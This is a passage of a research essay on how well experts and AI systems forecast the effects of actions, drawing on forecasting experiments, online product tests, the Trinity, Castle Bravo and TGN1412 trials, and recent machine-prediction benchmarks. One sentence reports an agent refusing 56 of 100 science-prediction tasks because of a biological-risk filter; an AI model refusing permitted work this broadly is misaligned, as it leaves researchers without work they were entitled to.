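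The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran one of the best-known tests, published in 2018 as *Predicting Experimental Results*. Online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately as often as they could. Each group had a different incentive, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three levels of pay, from about 1,500 points with no bonus to almost 2,200 with the highest, and asked them to forecast the results of 15 other versions.

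The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, which suggests that much of their error differed from person to person and cancelled out. Senior and highly cited academics were no better than the rest. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the 15 versions.

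The experts shared some mistakes. For example, a sizeable minority expected a very small payment to reduce effort by making the task feel less worthwhile, an effect psychologists had reported elsewhere, but this didn't happen. Knowing the literature can make a forecast worse if the published effect doesn't carry over.

Forecasters did much worse at predicting the results of an exercise trial by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population. In this one, 30 scientists working in small teams designed 54 four-week programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people small rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

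Public-health professors, practitioners of applied behavioural science and members of the public failed to predict which programmes would work best, and on average they expected effects about nine times too large.

It is tempting to conclude that people understand key-pressing and don't understand exercise, and this may be partly true. But the difference in ranking could also arise without any difference in skill. Suppose forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of e, the true effects of the options have a standard deviation of t, and the two are unrelated. If researchers measure the results precisely, the correlation between forecasts and results is

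t/√(t² + e²).

If e is 10 and t is 12, the correlation is 0.77. If e stays at 10 but the options are closer together, with t equal to 2, the correlation drops to 0.20. The same forecasters, making errors of the same size, would look good in the first trial and nearly useless in the second. The key-pressing experiment included very different incentives, while the gym programmes all came from specialists with the same goal. Each programme also had only about 1,100 participants on average, so chance would have disturbed the observed order, and even a perfect forecaster would not have matched it exactly.

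One likely cause of the ninefold overestimate is that forecasters learn about interventions from published successes. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared behavioural nudges in academic journals with the complete trial records of two American organisations that run nudges for governments. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the complete records. Someone who read only the journals could therefore expect far too large an effect, even if their reasoning was sound.

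Picking a winner after seeing the results also exaggerates its effect, because the top result in a large set is usually partly due to luck. *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost student numeracy* (Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 kinds of email, sent to some 140,000 American teachers, with a simple reminder. The best kind increased pupils' progress in an online maths programme by 5.06%, or 3.30% after correcting for the choice of the best of 15. A forecast of 3.3% would have looked too low against the uncorrected figure.

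Trials also cover an unusual set of actions. Researchers have little reason to test something when everyone already knows the answer, such as whether closing a gym reduces visits. This leaves out the easy predictions, so forecasters look worse than they would on everyday choices. Ethics committees also reject interventions that seem likely to cause serious harm, so the record contains few dangerous actions. A good correlation between predictions and results for 15 ways to motivate typists is therefore almost no evidence about risk recall.

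### Online product tests

Technology companies run the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They show a changed version of a page to a random share of visitors and compare those visitors' behaviour with everyone else's. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft, and his colleagues have published summaries of how often the changes succeed.

Across Microsoft, about a third of the tested ideas improved the measure they were supposed to improve, a third made no clear difference, and a third made it worse. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of tests had positive results, as Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017). Someone had expected each of these changes to help and had spent time building it.

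A few small changes had very large effects. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. The managers who ranked the idea knew the product extremely well, but none of them foresaw its effect, and they gave it low priority. It waited for more than six months until an engineer, who could see that it would take little work, launched a test. Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an automatic alert meant to catch errors. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without noticeably worsening measures of user experience.

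In another Bing test, a bug caused the search engine to return very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements had become more useful relative to the results. Anyone who judged the change by those two numbers alone would have thought it was a big improvement. Kohavi and colleagues used the case to argue for better measures of success. It also shows that someone can correctly predict a measured result without foreseeing the impact on users.

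Even some apparent successes are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes really help, and the tests detect 80 of them. If 2.5% of the 900 useless or harmful changes appear to help by chance, that makes about 22 false successes, over a fifth of the 102 total. This is why experienced testers often repeat a surprising result before believing it.

Success rates of 10% to 33% are low partly because of good judgment. Staff discard plainly bad ideas before anyone builds them, and earlier teams have already made most of the obvious improvements to a mature product, so the changes left to test are small and uncertain. Staff can presumably tell that a blank page would do worse than the current one, but nobody runs that test. They also have little reason to think hard about a forecast when a test is easy to run and they can switch off a bad change within hours. Someone who had to get it right the first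 time might forecast more carefully, though it is not clear how much extra thought would have helped with the headlines.

### Ranking options, estimating effects and noticing surprises

Of the three tasks, people do best at ranking options, as long as the options differ a lot and someone averages several forecasts. The key-pressing experiment is the strongest evidence for this. Rankings were much weaker for bats at wind farms and failed for the gym programmes. A rough ranking could be enough for an agent choosing between a clearly safe action and a clearly reckless one, but an agent choosing between two dangerous actions couldn't use it to judge whether the better one was acceptable.

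Estimates of size are usually worse. The German lake model and the experts in the key-pressing study did well, but the lake modellers had measured the process, and the experts had three results from the same task. Without such data, errors by a factor of two or more seem common. An impact limit with a fixed threshold depends on these estimates.

Noticing unexpected effects is the hardest skill to assess, because the records contain only surprises that somebody eventually detected. Assessors seem good at listing the kinds of harm a familiar type of project can cause, since decades of similar projects have supplied the list and environmental laws now require assessors to work through it. No such list existed in the 1850s, when the US government surveyed routes for a transcontinental railroad. Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel, in the Environment Canada volume, point out that the survey reports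 did not mention what became one of the railroad's worst effects, the near-extinction of the bison, the continent's most important wildlife species. However, Congress had asked for a practicable route, not an account of the railroad's effects on animals.

Planners can list every kind of impact and still misjudge how severe one will be. In the same volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee compared accidents at energy facilities with planners' earlier analyses. The planners of an underground oil store in Louisiana had considered fires but expected only localised ones. In September 1978, workers were removing pipe from a well when oil came up and its vapour caught fire. The accident killed one worker and released 72,000 barrels of oil, and the fire burned for six days.

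Regulators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had analysed what would happen if the plant lost cooling water through a large break. In March 1979, it instead lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation turned off the emergency pumps.

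## Case histories of dangerous first trials

Planners of an oil depot or a power station can usually learn from similar sites that have run for years. Some actions have no such history, and the first full trial can do the harm. This was true of the first nuclear explosion in 1945, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 and a London drug trial in 2006. In each case, specialists predicted the outcome and acted on their prediction.

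These cases are well known because the stakes were extreme or the forecast failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. This selection problem is more severe than the one in the records of ordinary projects. If the 1945 forecast had been wrong, for example, nobody would have survived to record the failure. But a single case can show that something is possible and how it happened.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air

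Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. Physicists building the first atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might start a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Emil Konopinski calculated that it would not, and Hans Bethe and Edward Teller confirmed this before the Trinity test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Enrico Fermi's colleagues already knew the bomb couldn't ignite the air when he jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth.

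Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after Trinity. The report compares the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose.

1. Nitrogen nuclei collide and react, and the particles they produce carry away the energy.
2. Those particles share their energy with the nuclei and electrons around them.
3. The electrons give off much of their share as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the region hot.
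4. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

The physicists defined a "safety factor", the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. Experiments had measured nitrogen's reactions with neutrons and with helium nuclei, which even at their peak were only about a sixteenth as likely as the physicists assumed for nitrogen with nitrogen. They also considered whether steam rising from a heated ocean could add enough hydrogen to change the result.

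Even on these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Reaching that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to radiation already passing through it, which would raise the safety factor.

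Konopinski and his colleagues still saw a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

This is a success for foresight, because the physicists used general knowledge to correctly predict the effect of an action that nobody had taken. It helped that they only had to show that losses would exceed gains, so they could replace each unknown with a pessimistic guess. An agent could use the same method wherever it can put a limit on everything that might cause harm.

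Small experiments supplied some of the numbers, but none could test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Trinity's safe explosion also provided little evidence that later, much hotter bombs would be safe, because the safety factor was lowest at the highest temperatures.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested its first solid-fuel hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers of the test, called Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly double the top of that range.

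According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. One of the fishermen died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as almost inert, but a fast neutron can split it into tritium and helium and release a slower neutron, which can then make more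 tritium from lithium-6.

This explanation is probably wrong, though it would make the case a textbook example of omission. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and its modern computer models show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. At their request, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory checked this with its own models and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

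The lithium explanation was believable because scientists had known little about the reaction. In March 1954, a published estimate put the likelihood of one form of the reaction at 50 millibarns. By July, the estimate for the whole reaction was 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. People had found a gap in what scientists originally knew and concluded that it had caused the error. A person or machine that learns from its failures can make the same mistake and correct the wrong part of its model.

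Bravo therefore shows that experts can badly misjudge the size of an effect, but it doesn't show that they overlooked its cause. In the same series of tests, one bomb yielded far less than forecast and two yielded more than double their forecasts, according to Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle*.

The Bravo forecast was wrong by a factor of two and a half, which is more than the smallest safety factor in the ignition calculation. But the two calculations had different purposes. The Bravo designers gave their best guess, which could be wrong in either direction, while Konopinski and his colleagues made assumptions that erred toward overstating the danger. People who want to avoid harm need a forecast that errs in that direction, even if it is a poor estimate of what will happen.

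Smaller trials could have helped only in part, because testing one component doesn't improve a forecast if the error lies elsewhere. By late 1954, scientists had measured the lithium-7 reaction directly in the laboratory. If Bates and Chadwick are right, measuring it before the test would have filled a real gap in the designers' knowledge but left the forecast about as wrong.

### The TGN1412 drug trial

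TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases, such as rheumatoid arthritis, and some cancers of the immune system. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of immune cells called T cells, and activated these cells without the other signal they normally need. In animals, this mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

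The company tested the drug on rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys because it attached to their CD28 about as strongly as to the human version. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Levels of some cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation, rose moderately, but the monkeys showed no signs of illness. The company chose a first human dose of 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times smaller than the monkeys' weekly dose.

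On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and within 90 minutes all six men given the drug had widespread inflammation. Their typical level of TNF-α, a cytokine, rose from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre in the first hour. Within 16 hours, they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but one spent 21 days in intensive care and lost tissue on his fingers and toes.

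Investigators found no contamination or manufacturing error. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys tested, though some researchers had suspected a slight difference. Human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has had before, carry CD28, but the monkeys' equivalent cells don't, which nobody knew in 2006, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. In the volunteers, the drug activated the effector memory T cells, which set off the flood of cytokines.

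This is a clearer case of omission than Castle Bravo. The monkeys lacked the mechanism that caused the harm, so the 500-fold margin offered little protection, and even a much higher dose would probably not have revealed the danger.

The researchers had foreseen this kind of harm but misjudged how severe it could be. TeGenero had mentioned a possible release of cytokines in its information for investigators, and similar antibodies had caused one in some patients. The planners at the Louisiana oil store had likewise expected fires, but only small ones.

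### A lower dose and one volunteer at a time

Researchers would have arrived at a much lower dose by estimating the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than starting from the highest dose that seemed harmless in animals. In a later presentation, Sims put that lowest dose at about 0.001 mg/kg for TGN1412, the dose at which the drug would initially occupy 10% of the CD28 molecules it could attach to.

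In a simple model of binding, a dose d occupies a share d/(d + k) of these molecules, where k is the dose that occupies half of them. If 0.001 mg/kg occupies 10%, k is 0.009 mg/kg. The volunteers' dose of 0.1 mg/kg would then occupy 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. An official expert group calculated 86% to 91%, and a laboratory method described in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later gave about 45% to 80%. By any of these estimates, the volunteers' dose, which looked tiny next to the monkeys', was enough to produce close to half the possible effect or well over half.

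The short gaps between infusions also made the harm worse. With eight people starting ten minutes apart, the last infusion would have begun 70 minutes after the first. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms before the last one received the drug. If staff had treated one man and waited two hours, they could have spared the other five who received the drug.

The British expert group made 22 recommendations, as Day (2006), in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, reported. European regulators issued guidance on first human trials in 2007 and revised it after a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016, in which one volunteer died and five others went to hospital. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) asks researchers to do the following:

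- Choose a starting dose for healthy volunteers that should be too low to have the drug's intended effect, unless there is a strong scientific reason for a higher one.
- Justify the choice of animal, since a close match between human and animal molecules does not guarantee similar effects.
- Normally give the drug to one person first, then wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group.
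- Stop if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or if two in the same group have severe but less serious ones.

These rules mostly limit the damage from a wrong forecast, but someone still has to be the first to take the drug. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that TGN1412 later returned to trials as TAB08, at a much lower dose and after researchers had developed a better test on human cells. They knew what to look for in that test because of the failed trial.

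Testing on one person first protects others only when harm appears quickly. In the early 1990s, researchers tested fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had shown no toxic reactions at a hundred times the human dose, and Attarwala reports that a pilot study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, initially showed no liver damage. In the next trial, the first patient became seriously ill in the thirteenth week. After the researchers stopped the drug for everyone, seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only after liver transplants. The drug enters human mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, through a transporter that *Beyond Body Weight* describes as specific to humans.

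### When a calculated risk is too small to believe

A forecaster who says that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance is assuming that the argument behind the number is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far higher than one in a billion. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall risk is

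P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The second part is the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, and the overall risk can't be lower than that. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

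or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
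| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

A calculation that gives a lower risk makes almost no difference unless it is also more reliable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify a number that small. For ordinary risks, such as one in ten, a small chance of a flaw in the argument hardly matters.

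A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

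That analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets could do the calculation. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected the error. The corrected estimate of the risk was still very low, below one in a trillion.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the least certain number in the formula, because many mistakes are harmless or make an action look more dangerous than it is. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give this risk. The formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny risk estimate is unreliable than for producing a correct one.

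One objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since even an argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel out for an action with a plausible route to disaster. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the overall risk is still about one in ten million.

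The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The table's third row shows how much this helps. But TeGenero's tests on two species of monkey were not independent, because neither species showed the reaction that the drug caused in humans.

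## Tests of machine prediction

A machine could supply the second, independent prediction that TeGenero's tests on two species of monkey did not provide. It would be useful only if it predicted well and made different mistakes from the people it was checking. Researchers have tested how well machines predict falling objects, the results of laboratory experiments and policy trials, and world events. In all of these tests, the machine makes a prediction but doesn't act on it.

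### What happens after a hand lets go

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its environment will change, including in response to actions. Some developers present video generators as world models, because a program that can continue a video has to predict what happens next in it. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on a simple prediction. The researchers made 62 recordings of a ball, a cube or a spinning top falling. They cut each recording at the moment of release and again at the moment of impact, and the generators had to continue the video from each cut.

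The table shows what the models did in the 48 clips per model that ended at the release.

| Model | Object released | Object then hit the surface | Typical delay before release | Average acceleration (real value 9.81 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 1.73 s | 5.35 |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 0.94 s | 4.47 |
| Cosmos-3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.23 s | 8.09 |
| PhyWorld | 33.3% | 31.2% | 0.22 s | 3.36 |
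| MAGI-1 | 2.1% | 0% | Too few to measure | Too few to measure |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 0% | 0% | None | None |

Runway and Veo nearly always made the object fall, but often left it hanging first. If only the first second of video counts, their release rates drop to 23% and 54%. Once the fall began, it took about as long as a real one. The input may partly explain the delay, because these two models received a single still frame, while the other four received a short stretch of video. But a robot that relied on such a prediction would plan for an extra second to catch a falling glass.

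MAGI-1 and Cosmos-Predict-2.5 mostly kept the object still. They often did so even in the clips that ended at the impact, where the object should have bounced, rolled or toppled. In 17 of those clips, Veo dropped the object again instead of showing what followed. Cosmos-3 came closest to the right acceleration on average, but its individual videos varied so much that the average means little.

The researchers also showed 15 people 20 still frames, with a description of what had just happened, and asked them to write what would come next and draw the object's path. After a release, 61% of the answers matched the first event that really happened, 52% matched the first event in Veo's video, and 1% matched the first event in Cosmos-Predict-2.5's. People were probably right more than 61% of the time, because the scoring treated "it will hit the floor" and "it will fall" as different answers.

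When Veo did produce a fall, its path was typically off by 0.4 of the object's size, compared with 0.75 for people's drawings. But Veo produced a measurable path in only seven of the 11 release clips in this comparison, and people are less accurate at drawing a path than at catching a ball. The study included too few people and clips to give a precise gap between human and machine foresight. It does show that some models fail to predict that anything will happen when people can easily tell that something will.

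### Equal scores and different mistakes

Other video models score about as well as people on harder questions. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 simulated clips from Physion, a test in which viewers predict whether two objects will touch. About 100 people had already judged each clip. The researchers trained a small extra network on about 8,000 similar clips to turn the output of a video model, V-JEPA2, into answers. These answers were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

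The model and the human majority gave different answers on 26.4% of the clips. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves disagreed on 4.8%. Two predictors that are each right 74% of the time would never disagree if they made identical mistakes, and would disagree on about 38% of clips (2 × 0.74 × 0.26) if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed 26.4% lies between these, so the model shared some but not all of the human majority's mistakes.

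That could make the model useful as a second opinion. But if the human majority was right about as often as the average person, we can infer from these figures that the model and the majority were both wrong on about 13% of the clips, so the model would have repeated about half of the majority's mistakes.

The model did better than people on clips of linked objects (75.6% against 63.8%) but worse on dominoes (58.2% against 68.7%). Li and colleagues suggest that it relies on visible cues, such as the arrangement of objects, and does less to simulate how events will unfold. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, and that the model might contain a better simulation than their extra network could extract.

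Two predictors with the same overall test score can differ in accuracy when the mix of situations changes. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of clip. People get 74% of each kind right, while a machine gets 90% of the first kind and 58% of the second, so both score 74% overall. If the machine is then used where the second kind of situation is nine times as common as the first, its accuracy falls to about 61%, while people's stays at 74%.

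V-JEPA2's results varied widely between tests. On Physion++, where the outcome depends on hidden properties such as friction and elasticity, its accuracy was still about 70%, but it disagreed with people on half the clips. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger version on pairs of videos, one of which showed something physically impossible. The test measured which video better fitted the model's own predictions, without training it on similar examples. The model chose correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people had scored about 96%.

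Practice on one task may not produce general knowledge either. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model that takes pictures and text, on computer-generated pictures of block towers. One version learned by trial, receiving a score for each answer, and another learned from examples of correct answers. On new pictures of the same kind, the two versions were 94% and 97% accurate at judging whether a tower was stable. On photographs of real wooden towers, they were 60% and 59% accurate, below the human average.

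Versions trained to move a misplaced top block back to the centre of its tower scored almost the maximum of 20. They scored slightly below zero when the block stood on the floor beside the tower, although the only difference was how far the block had to move sideways. The researchers could read a tower's stability from the model's internal activity even before any training, so the model had the relevant information but did not use it. These models were fairly small, and the largest models of 2026 may transfer their knowledge better. Still, the version that learned by trial had no clear advantage, which counts against the idea that a predictor gets a general model from trials.

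A model can also do well by remembering what is typical. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave models a video and one measurement, such as the size of a ball, and asked for another, such as its speed. This tests measurement rather than foresight, but it shows how models can fail when a situation is unusual. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53 out of 100 for numerical accuracy, close to people's 56. The researchers then multiplied the supplied measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700, which should have changed the answer in proportion. On the questions used for this check, ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56 to 15, because models tended to keep giving answers that would be normal in everyday life.

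### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models can draw on far more than video. They are trained on textbooks, papers and trial reports, and many can now run scientific software. Forecasting an experiment is also closer to forecasting an action's impact, since the experimenter chooses what to do and then measures the result.

In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the results of only about 20% of a set of natural-science experiments, and some language models did slightly better. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They were right on about 80% of the questions they rated most predictable and 5% of those they rated least predictable. This made their forecasts more useful than the models' despite the similar accuracy, because an expert could act on the predictable cases and run trials for the rest.

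The models in *SciPredict* had no web access. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI agents that had web access, scientific software and a powerful processor, but no laboratory. Each task described a set of real experiments, such as one chemical reaction with 13 different additives, and the agent had eight hours to rank the experiments by their measured results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

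The agents were tested on 100 tasks from recently published studies. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, but on only 44 of the tasks, because a safety filter for biological risks made it refuse the rest. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 over all 100. Across all the agents, a typical run put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Setting GPT-6 Astra to its maximum effort made it run almost five times as long without improving its rankings.

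The researchers left out easy series, such as those where the result simply rises with the amount of one ingredient, and chose many tasks because they were suitably difficult for GPT-6 Astra. The scores therefore don't show how well agents would predict an average experiment. But the agents did no better on another 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which the researchers had not selected using any model's scores. Tu and colleagues did not report how well human chemists or biologists would have done.

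The agents agreed with one another more than with reality. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other and 0.33 with the measured results. This limits how much anyone could gain by combining them. If each agent has a correlation of ρ with the truth and r with every other agent, the average of a very large number of agents has a correlation with the truth of

ρ/√r = 0.33/√0.52 ≈ 0.46.

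This is only approximate, because it treats the rankings as ordinary measurements. If the agents had nothing in common except what they got right, their rankings would correlate with each other at only about 0.11 (0.33²), and a large enough group would rank almost perfectly. But they also shared assumptions, such as that more of some property always gives a higher result, so asking a second AI system is a weaker check than it seems.

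Language models have done better at forecasting trials in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models forecast how much each intervention would change each outcome. To keep them from remembering the answers, Vivalt used results first released after each model's training data ended.

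GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. If an intervention raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, for example, a typical forecast would have been about 0.05 or 0.15. That error is sizeable relative to the effect, but small enough to tell a weak intervention from a strong one. A line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so the forecasts showed no sign of the ninefold overestimates that people made in the gym trial.

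The models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider. This is much better calibration than *SciPredict* found. The newer models may explain part of the difference, but the subject probably matters too, since most effects in economics trials are small and a forecaster can learn roughly how small.

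Vivalt did not collect human forecasts of the same trials, so the study doesn't show whether the models beat experts. Its sample also favours trials with detailed plans and clearly reported results, which may be easier to forecast. A bigger limitation for the safety argument is that few of the interventions made things worse, and the models forecast few harmful effects, so a predictor could do very well on this test even with poor risk recall.

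### Forecasting world events

The best evidence on how machines compare with skilled people comes from questions about world events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run a series of tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

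Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

| Tournament | Professionals' lead over the bots (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
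| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

In about a year, the bots went from clearly losing to nearly tying, so comparisons from 2024 or 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still each outscored every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

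*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports a similar result from another test, with AI systems likely matching people who have outstanding forecasting records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges them to be close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his view fits the tournament results.

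### What will happen and what an action would change

Success on these questions is only partial evidence that a machine can predict the impact of an action. Someone can read news about OpenAI's plans and forecast whether it will file to sell shares. That takes skill, but it doesn't require knowing what an early filing would do to the company.

Good forecasting habits can be unhelpful for judging an action's impact. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome." This is sound advice because most things don't change much in a few months. But a bot that predicted little change from every action would miss the dangerous ones.

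Conditional questions don't fully test whether a forecaster can predict the effect of an action. Suppose the organisers of a tournament ask whether inflation will exceed 4% next year if the central bank raises interest rates. They can score the answers only if the bank does raise rates, which it is more likely to do when inflation is already a threat. A forecaster who predicts high inflation after a rise may therefore score well, even though the rise itself pushes inflation down. The score rewards accurate estimates of P(high inflation | rise), the probability of high inflation given that the bank chose to raise rates. Someone deciding whether to raise rates needs P(high inflation | do(rise)), the probability of high inflation if rates are raised regardless of what would normally lead the bank to raise them.

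*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested language models against a large experiment on climate attitudes. The models predicted how participants would answer questions, both with and without an intervention meant to change their views. They were about equally accurate at predicting the answers, but some were much worse than others at predicting how much the intervention changed those answers.

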